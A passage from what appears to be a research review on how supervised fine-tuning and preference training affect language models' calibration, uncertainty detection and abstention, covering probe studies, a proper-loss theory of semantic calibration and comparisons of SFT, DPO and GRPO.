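| Neuron restoration | 256 | 3.9 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

Neuron restoration is the fastest method here and reduces accuracy the least. Mixing "I don't know" examples into the original fine-tuning did much worse, with a refusal gap of only 5.7 points.

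The repair is weaker evidence about the cause of the damage. It copies weights from the original model, so it could restore a signal that fine-tuning erased as well as one it only blocked. The choice of neurons also matters less than the term "honesty-critical" suggests. When Shi and colleagues reset the same number of randomly chosen neurons and applied the same adjustment, they still got an F1 of 65.4 and a gap of 36.3 points. That is about two-thirds of the F1 improvement and nearly half of the gap improvement they got with the selected neurons.

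F1 can also rise because a model refuses more questions of every kind. On FalseQA, neuron restoration raised F1 from 56.5 to 68.3, but the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 points to 17.6. If the test contains equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, these scores imply that the model refused about 50% of the false-premise questions and 26% of the sound ones before the repair, and 89% and 71% after it. On such a test, a model that refused every question would have an F1 of 66.7. The same calculation for refusal-aware tuning gives 86% and 65%. The rebound within 60 updates came from that kind of training on FalseQA, so it may have been partly a general increase in refusals. On the other four benchmarks, neuron restoration widened the gap by 9 to 22 points, so it did improve the model's choice of what to refuse there.

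### Errors that become easier to detect

The prediction about repeated samples has more direct support. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B) on three sets of short-answer questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open require the model to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. Each training run used 2,500 questions and a prompt asking for a short phrase.

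They then tried to identify wrong answers with seven detectors. Three draw ten samples and measure how much the samples agree. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Two others use the probability of the answer, and the last two measure how spread out the model's token predictions are.

LoRA and two similar methods raised accuracy by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Averaged over these methods, the AUROC of the detectors based on agreement or answer probability rose for every model and dataset, by up to 14 points. Training all the weights gave a similar pattern. With Qwen on TriviaQA, for instance, the AUROC of answer probability rose from 0.81 to 0.90. Detectors based on token predictions improved less consistently, and some got worse.

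Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to more uniform answers. On TriviaQA, full fine-tuning cut the average length of Llama's answers from 7.1 tokens to 4.0, and the standard deviation from 4.30 to 1.61. Uniformity may help because the probabilities then depend less on phrasing and more on the answer itself.

To check whether a short format was enough, they gave the original Llama model examples of short answers in its prompt. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, its answers became shorter on average but no more uniform in length, and the detectors based on agreement did slightly worse. On SQuAD, where the model can copy a phrase from the passage, the prompt did make answers more uniform, and detection improved. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the spread in length across the test questions, while the detectors depend on variation among sampled answers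 to the same question.

Fine-tuning also removed nearly all of the models' few refusals. On NQ-Open, the original Llama model declined 106 of 1,805 questions, while the versions trained with LoRA and similar methods declined at most three. Terse training can therefore hide a model's doubt from readers while making its errors easier for an outside detector to find.

### What the probes detect

Hu and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether an answer was correct. After fine-tuning with LoRA and similar methods, the probes generally did better on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open they did worse in all nine combinations of model and method, by 1 to 5 points of AUROC. They still scored between 0.71 and 0.75 on NQ-Open, so most of the signal remained. Partly because of these mixed results, Hu and colleagues do not describe their finding as an improvement in "uncertainty awareness".

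Predicting correctness is a harder test of self-knowledge than the FalseQA probes of Shi and colleagues. A classifier could learn to recognise an odd question, such as one about a Tour de France finish in Tokyo, without any information about what the model knows. Stable probe results on FalseQA may therefore show only that fine-tuning preserved the distinction between two types of question.

Even a probe for correctness may miss many errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked Llama 3 8B's attention to the subject of each question and divided its errors into two groups by how much its prediction changed. If the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is relying on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If it says an obscure person was born in Portland, it has little to rely on. Probes separated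 errors like the Portland one from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but for errors like the Chicago one the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69. The activations mostly reflected whether the model was recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer was right.

The same limit affected training. A model trained to refuse questions that had produced errors of the Portland kind refused 82% of new questions of that kind, while one trained on the Chicago kind refused only 33%. A fine-tuned model may therefore keep all the self-knowledge it had and still be unable to recognise many of its errors.

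A probe trained on the original model can also keep marking questions as answerable when the fine-tuned model gets them wrong. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe to predict how accurately Llama 2 7B answers questions about a given person or thing, then fine-tuned the model on paragraphs about other subjects. They selected 85 entities for which the probe had missed a fall in accuracy. Accuracy on these dropped from 50% to 24%, while the probe's prediction went from 46% to 49%. When they copied the model's intermediate representation of the entity past most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were still in the model, but the later layers were suppressing them, which supports the idea that fine-tuning can block the expression of knowledge without removing it.

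The evidence from model activations that fine-tuning removes self-knowledge is weaker. Shen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned chat models stopped abstaining altogether, plotted Llama's final-layer activations before and after training. Activations for known facts and fictional ones formed separate clusters in the original model but overlapped after full fine-tuning. But such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, and a probe using every dimension might still separate known facts from fictional ones.

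### Recovery or relearning

Small amounts of training quickly change how readily a model answers, in either direction. The LoRA runs of Hu and colleagues removed nearly all of Llama's refusals on NQ-Open in about 40 updates (2,500 questions in batches of 64). Sixty updates seem too few to teach a model the limits of its knowledge from scratch, but a model might learn to refuse that quickly without recovering any knowledge of those limits.

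*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and used the relative probability of "yes" as a confidence score. In the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, the score had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Training the model directly on this judgement raised the AUROC to 0.73, and training it first on facts and then on the judgement gave the same result. The model could barely judge whether it would answer correctly before any of this training, so good performance after retraining cannot show that fine-tuning had preserved that ability.

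If a model can be retrained to answer some questions and say "I don't know" to others, it must have some feature that distinguishes them. To show that an earlier ability survived fine-tuning, researchers would need to give the same "I don't know" examples to a comparable model that had never learned to abstain, and check whether the fine-tuned model learned faster.

### Longer training can damage the signal

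Fu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on facts sometimes made self-judgement worse. The AUROC of the "yes" score fell in six of seven models, most sharply in Qwen 2.5 3B, from 0.74 to 0.52. In a longer experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct five times over on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on those questions but fell from 67% to 55% on new trivia questions. On the new questions, the AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.73 to 0.54 and that of semantic entropy ended at 0.53, both near chance.

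This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found on the same dataset with similar models. A likely reason is that they trained less, going through half as many questions only once, at a fifth of the learning rate. The fall in accuracy on new questions also resembles the damage to existing knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found after long training. Light training on terse answers therefore seems to leave the uncertainty signal largely usable, while heavy training can remove it from the model's samples as well as its wording.

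Some of the signal may survive even then. Fu and colleagues took added weights that other researchers had trained to make the original Qwen model report its confidence, and attached them to the heavily trained model. The reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 on new questions, compared with 0.81 in the original model. The added weights also change the model's answers, so this is not a clean measure of how much of the signal remained.

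Fine-tuning did less damage when Fu and colleagues sampled the model's own replies, replaced only the wrong answer in each, and computed the loss on the replacement alone. In their example, the model writes "I think the author was Charlotte Brontë", and training teaches it to write "Jane Austen" in place of the wrong name. The words "I think" stay in the text but don't count toward the loss. On new questions, the "yes" score then had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.52 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.69 originally, and accuracy did not fall. They also used a lower learning rate, so the format of the targets may not account for the whole difference.

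## When sampled answers are calibrated: one-word, full-sentence and reasoned replies compared

The fine-tuning experiments so far rarely isolate the effect of answer format, because their datasets also differ in their facts or in the steps they spell out. Nakkiran and colleagues isolated it by prompting the same models to answer the same questions in up to three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, and reasoning followed by an answer. Base models were about as well calibrated when they answered in one word as in a sentence, but on mathematics they were worse calibrated when they reasoned first. They also propose a theory of why this happens, which has consequences for training on each format.

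### Grouping answers by meaning

The measurement relies on a collapsing function, B. It takes a question x and a reply z and returns the answer that the reply gives, whatever the wording. "1903", "It was 1903" and "The first Tour took place in 1903" all fall into the same class. The model's probability for a class k is the total probability of the replies in it:

π(k | x) = sum of p(z | x) over all replies z with B(x, z) = k

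Semantic confidence is the probability of the largest class, which researchers estimate by sampling. Suppose 50 replies to the question about the first Tour de France are as follows.

| Answer | Replies | Wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1903 | 20 | "1903" (9), "It was 1903" (7), a longer sentence (4) |
| 1904 | 13 | various |
| 1901 | 10 | various |
| Other years | 7 | various |

The most common answer, 1903, appears in 20 of the 50 replies, so semantic confidence is 40%. The most common exact wording appears in only nine, or 18%.

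To test whether 40% is the right level, researchers collect all the questions with about 40% semantic confidence and check how often the most common answer is right. If there are 200 such questions and the most common answer is right on 80, the model is semantically calibrated at that level. The model is overconfident if that answer is right on only 50, and underconfident if it is right on 120.

Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answer from one-word and reasoned replies with a simple program, and from full sentences with another language model, Qwen3 14B. On factual questions, they also used Qwen3 14B to check whether two answers, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA", meant the same thing. They measured miscalibration with SmoothECE, a variant of expected calibration error that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

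Semantic confidence also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, which Nakkiran and colleagues used, the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities first. If one single-token answer has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, the first then appears in 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of samples, although the model itself has not changed. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, criticise fixing the temperature by rule of thumb and adjust it to improve estimates of semantic confidence.

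### Why predicting tokens might calibrate whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibrated semantic confidence can be a by-product of minimising the pretraining loss, even though that loss scores one token at a time and never groups answers by meaning. They reason that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple change.

Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a large group of questions, but its leading answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every reply that gives the leading answer by 0.643, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to one, lowers semantic confidence to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

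When the leading answer is right, the correct reply now has 0.6/0.7 of its former probability, and the loss rises by 0.154. When it is wrong, the correct reply has 0.4/0.3 of its former probability, and the loss falls by 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

The wording of the replies doesn't matter, because the change scales the probability of every phrasing of an answer by the same factor. If training has already made all such improvements, the model can't be miscalibrated in this way.

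The argument depends on the loss being proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy, the loss used in both pretraining and SFT, is proper.

### The equivalence theorem

Nakkiran and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For a question x with reference answer y, let c be the model's semantic confidence, and let r be 1 if y falls in the model's leading class and 0 if it does not. The model is semantically calibrated if, at every confidence level,

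E[r | c] = c

Now let τ be any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. It defines a changed model, which multiplies the probability of every reply in the leading class by exp(τ(c)) and then rescales:

p_τ(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c)) if z gives the leading answer, and p(z | x) otherwise

In the example, τ(0.7) is ln 0.643, or −0.44. According to the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every τ,

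E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p_τ(y | x)]

A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its semantic confidence alone would lower its average loss. A calibrated model may still be far from the lowest possible loss, because it could lack many facts and still be calibrated about the answers it gives.

The proof is short. Apply only a fraction ε of the change, so that the multiplier is exp(ετ(c)). The loss on one question then changes by

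ln(1 − c + c × exp(ετ(c))) − ετ(c) × r

At ε = 0, the average slope of this expression is E[τ(c) × (c − r)]. For a calibrated model, c − r averages zero at every confidence level, so the slope is zero for any τ. Because the expression is convex in ε, ε = 0 is then a minimum, and no change lowers the loss. If the model is miscalibrated at some confidence level, we can choose a τ that is nonzero only at that level and has the sign that makes the slope negative. A small positive ε then lowers the loss.

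A further result shows that a model is close to calibrated if and only if these changes could lower its loss only slightly. But the possible reduction shrinks roughly with the square of the miscalibration. Correcting a confidence from 70% to 60% lowers the loss by 0.023, while correcting it from 70% to 68% lowers the loss by about 0.001. Training therefore only weakly favors correcting small errors.

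### What remains conjecture

The theorem relates calibration to loss, but it does not prove that real models have made all these improvements. That requires two more steps, which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved.

| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| A model that can predict its own distribution of answers can easily learn the changes | Proof that a small addition to the model could compute the changes, but not that training would find it |
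| Training has already made any helpful change that is easy to learn | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker result |
| A model that none of the changes would improve is calibrated | Proof, in both directions |

The first step is needed because a language model writes one token at a time and cannot directly rescale whole replies. It has to change the probability of each next token, and the right factor turns out to be

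1 + (exp(τ(c)) − 1) × g

where g is the probability that the reply will end in the leading answer, given the text so far including that token.

Suppose the model answers the Tour question in a sentence, with 70% confidence in its leading answer, 1903. Openings such as "The first Tour took place in" and "It was in" leave g at about 0.7, so they all get the same factor, 1 − 0.357 × 0.7 = 0.75, which cancels out in the rescaling. When the model reaches the year, the token "1903" has g = 1 and gets a factor of 0.643, while "1904" has g = 0 and keeps a factor of 1. The whole correction happens at this one token, and the only thing the model needs for it is its confidence in 1903.

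The correction is harder in a reasoned reply. Once the model has written that the race came "about three years later" than 1900, it may put 99.9% on "1903". Multiplying that by 0.643 and rescaling still leaves more than 99%. The model would have to make the correction earlier, when it chooses its steps, which would require predicting the answer each step leads to. It usually cannot do this for a difficult problem, because it needs to write out the steps to find the answer.

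The second step is an assumption about how well training works. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that a proper loss alone does not ensure calibration. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes/no outcome, on data where the true probability is 0% on the left, 50% across a middle region and 100% on the right. An S-shaped curve can't follow these steps, so the fitted model is badly miscalibrated even at its lowest loss. A large neural network can represent far more adjustments to its predictions, and they suggest that a well-trained one will already have made the simple adjustments that lower its loss.

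The theory also assumes that test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the answer people usually write is often false.

### Three styles on the same questions

The experiments consist of over 650 evaluations of base and instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and a few others. An instruct model is a chat model that has gone through some form of post-training. Two of the four datasets contain math problems, which are grade-school word problems in GSM8K and mostly competition-level in OpenMathInstruct-2. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions, and SimpleQA's are deliberately hard.

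Each prompt began with five solved examples in the desired style. One example asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. In the one-word style, the answer is just the number. In the sentence style, it is "Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May combined". The wording varies across the sentence-style examples so that the model varies its own. In the CoT style, the example works out the 24 clips for May and then the total of 72 before giving the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues used the CoT style only for mathematics. For each dataset, they sampled 50 replies to each of up to 10,000 questions.

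| Models | One word | Full sentence | CoT (mathematics only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Nearly all well calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 in the one-word and sentence styles, but between 0.20 and 0.23 in the CoT style. Mathematics alone therefore doesn't explain the larger errors. When a base model has to answer a competition problem immediately, it is often wrong, but its sampled answers also vary enough that its confidence roughly matches its accuracy.

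Model size made little difference to calibration. Base models with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated in the direct styles, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the theory, in which calibration requires a model to predict its own answers but not to get them right.

These results count against the idea that a one-word format itself causes overconfidence. A single reply of "1903" from a base model expresses no doubt, but the spread of the model's replies still reflects how often it is right. Full-sentence replies do not improve this calibration, as the theory predicts. But the instruct models were often overconfident in both styles, so their overconfidence must come mainly from something other than reply length.

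The comparison covers calibration but not discrimination. The one-word results for mathematics are also harder to interpret, because some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out reasoning even when the prompt asked for only the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded replies to the one-word prompt that were longer than 15 characters, so the results for a model that often ignored the format include only the replies that followed it.

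### Imitation and preference training in one family

One difference between an instruct model and its base model is the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The template seems to explain only a small part of the instruct model's worse calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that the template added 2.7 points to the calibration error on a multiple-choice exam, while post-training added 13.1.

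The theoretical argument for calibration still applies after SFT, because SFT minimises cross-entropy. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, since neither has a proper loss over answers, but it doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after SFT on instructions, and one with DPO added after SFT. In the sentence style, the DPO model was markedly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated instruct models because all three share the same pretraining. But it covers only one lineage, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new loss.

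Two other studies that measured different kinds of confidence also found lower calibration error after SFT than after DPO. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used the same data for both methods and report errors of 0.034 after SFT and 0.117 after DPO. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, report errors on trivia of 0.163 for the SFT version of Olmo 2 7B and 0.196 for the DPO version that followed it, but SFT had already made calibration worse than in the base model. A proper loss therefore does not guarantee that SFT will preserve calibration.

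The abstracts of the Mistral study's two versions differ on what breaks calibration. In the preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues blame instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, while in the conference version they blame instruction tuning in general. The preprint's narrower wording better fits both their theory and the Mistral comparison.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

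The theory's main condition is that the model can predict its distribution of answers from the question alone. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues did so on GSM8K in three steps.

1. They sampled 50 replies to each question from a base model and reduced each reply to its final answer.
2. They trained a small LoRA adapter on the same model to produce those final answers directly from the question.
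3. On 2,000 other questions, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base model's distribution of answers and the adapter's.

If the base model's samples split 60%, 20% and 20% between three answers and the adapter predicts the same split, the divergence is zero. If the adapter predicts 30%, 30% and 40%, the divergence is 0.20. The test is demanding for CoT replies because the adapter has to predict, without reasoning, the answer that the reasoning would have reached, including any mistakes.

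They repeated this for five Qwen2.5 base models in all three styles, giving 15 combinations. Combinations with low divergence also had low calibration error. Both were high for the CoT replies and for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) when it answered in full sentences.

That small model is the most useful case because it wrote ordinary sentences and was still poorly calibrated where its answers were hard to predict. The CoT replies, by contrast, differ from the others in length, accuracy and much else, any of which could affect calibration. However, the small model is just one model in a correlation across 15 points, all from the same family and dataset.

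### Why reasoned answers looked underconfident

Base models with CoT are underconfident, though people usually worry about models being overconfident. The underconfidence comes from how semantic calibration handles a vote among sampled answers.

Suppose a base model reasons through the problem about Natalia's clips 50 times. Thirty replies end in 72, the right answer. The other 20 contain mistakes and end in a dozen different numbers, so 72 is easily the most common answer. Semantic confidence is 30/50, or 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues report that this is typical of GSM8K, where the most common answer is almost always right even if many samples disagree with it. On questions like this one, the most common answer would be right nearly 100% of the time at a confidence of 60%, a gap of almost 40 percentage points.

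Voting made PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, much more accurate on GSM8K. A single chain of reasoning gave the right answer 56.5% of the time, while the most common answer from 40 chains was right 74.4% of the time, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey.

For someone who sees only one reply, 60% is the correct confidence. If 72 is right and appears in 30 of 50 samples, a reply picked at random is right 60% of the time. The model is underconfident only when judged by the most common answer across many replies. An assistant that normally gives one reasoned answer would mislead its users if it reported nearly 100% confidence because the most common answer would have been right.

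The theorem still applies to the vote, so the base model has missed a large reduction in loss. If the leading answer is always right on such questions, raising the model's confidence in it from 60% to 80% would lower the loss by ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, more than ten times the gain in the earlier example. According to the theory, the model cannot make this change because it can't predict at the start of its reply which lines of reasoning lead to 72.

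Reasoned answers can also be overconfident. If 45 of 50 lines of reasoning make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, semantic confidence in that answer is 90%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, taking a majority vote lowered expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems in its benchmark. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that samples from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had an average agreement of 0.89 on similar questions, but the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right was only 0.20. Difficulty may also explain why the instruct models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident on grade-school problems with CoT but overconfident on competition problems.

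### From prompted styles to training formats

In all of these comparisons, the prompt set the style through its examples and sometimes an instruction, while the model's weights stayed the same. The results therefore show that a base model can reply in single words without losing calibration, but they don't show that it would stay calibrated after being trained on single-word answers.

There is only the theory to go on for that question. SFT on terse answers minimises the same proper loss as pretraining, and a model can usually predict its own one-word answers. The theory therefore implies that such training could leave semantic confidence calibrated, and it implies the same for training on full sentences. But this requires a low loss on new questions, and training directly lowers the loss only on the training questions.

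The losses on training questions and new questions stay close when a model makes a single pass over a large dataset, but they can separate when it makes many passes over a small one. Suppose each question has two plausible answers, and the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time on new questions. If the model puts 60% on that answer, its average loss on new questions is 0.67. If it memorises the training answers and learns to put 99% on its preferred answer everywhere, its loss falls to 0.01 on the training questions but rises to 1.85 on new ones. Błasiok and colleagues give this as one reason older image classifiers were overconfident, since they were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly.

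Overfitting of this kind might also explain why the mathematics models of Zhu and colleagues became poorly calibrated after fine-tuning on bare answers. If so, the cause would be the amount of training and the size of the dataset, and training on full sentences could do the same damage. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of training passes and the answer format separately.

The collapsing function discards hedges, so "I think it was 1903" and "1903" count as the same answer, and a model can be semantically calibrated without ever expressing doubt. However, the theorem holds for any way of grouping replies, including into hedged and unhedged ones. With that grouping, a model that can predict when it will hedge should be calibrated to the hedging in its training data. If it hedges in 70% of its samples for a question, the reference answers to similar questions should also hedge about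 70% of the time. If the reference answers never hedge, the model shouldn't either, which agrees with the earlier argument that a model trained on such answers stops hedging.

Under the theory, a model trained on CoT targets may or may not be calibrated. Training on reasoning might make the model's sampled lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often, which would raise semantic confidence whether or not that answer was right. Zhu and colleagues found a much lower calibration error after training on reasoning than after training on bare answers, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found a higher error with reasoning when they prompted base models. Only the models in Zhu and colleagues' comparison had been fine-tuned, and a base model's one-word answers are far better calibrated than those of the fine-tuned models.

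## Calibration measured before and after supervised fine-tuning

Under the proper-loss theory, SFT can leave a model calibrated but isn't guaranteed to, and measurements before and after training are mixed. Training on one-token answers cut calibration error by three-quarters in some experiments, while fine-tuning made confidence less reliable in others.

The concern that post-training harms calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which plotted confidence against accuracy before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models are well calibrated and chat models are not. But GPT-4's post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the plots cannot show the effect of supervised fine-tuning alone.

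### Training on one-token answers

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on single-token answers, the shortest possible target. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and, in separate runs, 500 messages to label "Safe" or "Unsafe". The models went through the data five times, and the researchers used the probability of the letter or label as the measure of confidence. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

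The table gives the ECE of the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Test | In the training data? | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| OpenBookQA | No | 0.190 | 0.046 | 0.115 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Yes | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.122 |
| XSTest | No | 0.230 | 0.119 | 0.202 |

SFT also lowered ECE for the two larger models on all four tests. GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did (74% versus 69% on CommonsenseQA), but most answers after GRPO still had a probability near 1.

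The two methods also differed in answer format: the GRPO models reasoned before they answered. After such reasoning, the final letter mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already reached. Yaldiz and colleagues checked this by replacing the original models' reasoning with reasoning from another question that had reached a different letter. On CommonsenseQA, the models switched to the new letter in 92% to 99% of cases and still gave it a probability near 1. The final letter's probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence for the reasoning models, though a reasonable one for the models that answered without reasoning.

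These results show that a model can become better calibrated by training on only bare letters. However, the starting models appear to be the released chat versions of Qwen3, which were extremely overconfident, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint by its results on the test set.

Xie and colleagues, also at Amazon, found a similar improvement in Qwen3 4B Instruct. Averaged over seven tasks, ECE was 0.163 before training, 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO on the same data. SFT also raised AUROC, a measure of discrimination, from 0.81 to 0.88, while GRPO left it unchanged. The training data included examples in which the model judges an answer by replying "Yes" or "No". On the open-ended tasks, confidence was the probability of "Yes", so SFT trained the confidence measure directly. But ECE also fell on the classification tasks, where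 confidence was the probability of the label itself. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it fell from 0.149 to 0.013.

The improvement affected how often the model looked up answers. Xie and colleagues had the model look up a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0% or 100%. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to over 80%.

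### Confidence that rises after accuracy stops

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that the effect of SFT on calibration depends on what the model already knows. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, into known and unknown by sampling answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, following the method of Gekhman and colleagues. They then fine-tuned the model on six datasets of equal size, with the share of known questions ranging from none to all. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and was already somewhat worse when a fifth of the questions were known.

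When the model was trained only on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising, averaging above 85% by the end for right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy and confidence rose together when all the training questions were unknown. After 600 steps, the confidence of the model trained on unknown questions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the model trained on known questions.

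This is the same kind of overfitting that many passes over a small dataset can cause. Once the model gives the right letter, its accuracy on that question cannot improve, but training can still lower the loss by pushing the letter's probability towards 100%.

Wang and colleagues designed a remedy, CogCalib, that treats known and unknown questions differently during training. It counts a question as known if the model's current loss on that question is below a threshold, which CogCalib updates as training proceeds. It uses the ordinary loss for unknown questions and adds a term for known ones that discourages extreme confidence. One version uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right token to the others.

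ECE on OpenBookQA was 0.025 with label smoothing, compared with 0.112 after ordinary SFT, and accuracy was slightly higher (85.6% versus 84.8%). Applying the extra term to every question lowered accuracy because it interfered with learning new material. Removing known questions from the data was unreliable, since deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on one test but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

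CogCalib does not lengthen the answers, so training on short answers does not have to produce this overconfidence. However, the main results compare only fine-tuned models, so they do not show how much of the remaining error existed before fine-tuning.

### Invented facts and longer answers

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B Instruct on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then gave it TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Ordinary SFT raised the Brier score by 0.147. Their method, FINCH, which takes smaller training steps when the loss is high, taught the model the new facts almost as well and raised the Brier score by 0.091.

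Part of this increase probably comes from lost accuracy, since ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 percentage points. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, each answer that changes from right to wrong raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. A fall of 13.9 points would then add 0.139 × 0.80 = 0.111 to the Brier score, about three-quarters of the increase. With FINCH, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, which would add about 0.02 on the same assumption. Most of the increase with FINCH must therefore have another cause, which suggests that FINCH preserves the model's knowledge better than its stated confidence.

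*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers more formats. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small and old BART to Qwen 2.5 14B, on English–Afrikaans translation, short answers from a passage (SQuAD) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). They computed twelve confidence scores for each model on each task, for a total of 216 combinations. After SFT, the scores got worse in 112 combinations, 43 of them with statistically significant changes, and better in 104, 47 of them with statistically significant changes.

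The paper measures how well each score ranks answers by quality, although it calls this calibration. Its measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on whether the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the least confident ones are removed. A ratio of 1 matches a perfect ranking, 0 matches a random one, and a negative ratio is worse than random. The ratio could change a lot during training, falling by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the data to the next.

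The near-even split is hard to interpret because several of the twelve scores measure doubt instead of confidence, and the count does not appear to correct for this. For BART on SQuAD, the ratio for average token probability rose by 0.626 and the ratio for token entropy, a measure of doubt, fell by 0.638. Both changes indicate better ranking, but the count includes one as an improvement and the other as a deterioration. Average token probability ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations.

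In the same experiments, probabilities often rose whether or not the answers improved. From one pass to the next, average token probability rose for 51% to 68% of test answers, depending on the model and task. With Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 45% of answers became more probable without improving, and only 8% became more probable and improved. In one TruthfulQA example, before SFT, a model gave a confidence score of 0.39 to the correct answer that lightning can strike the same place twice. After SFT, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

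### Base models and the chat template

Two studies compared base models with their released chat versions. The first, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), tested three such pairs on three multiple-choice tests. The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, had almost the same accuracy on MMLU before and after post-training (71.8% and 71.7%), but its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213.

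When Proskurina and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence in their chosen answers, the chat versions had lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the base models in six of nine comparisons. The base models' stated confidence was often far too low. On ARC-Easy, a school science test, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B were right 82% of the time. Average stated confidence was 49% for the base model and 90% for the chat version, so ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085.

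Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran each chat model on MMLU with and without the chat template. The template is itself an answer format, since SFT normally places the target in the assistant's turn. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
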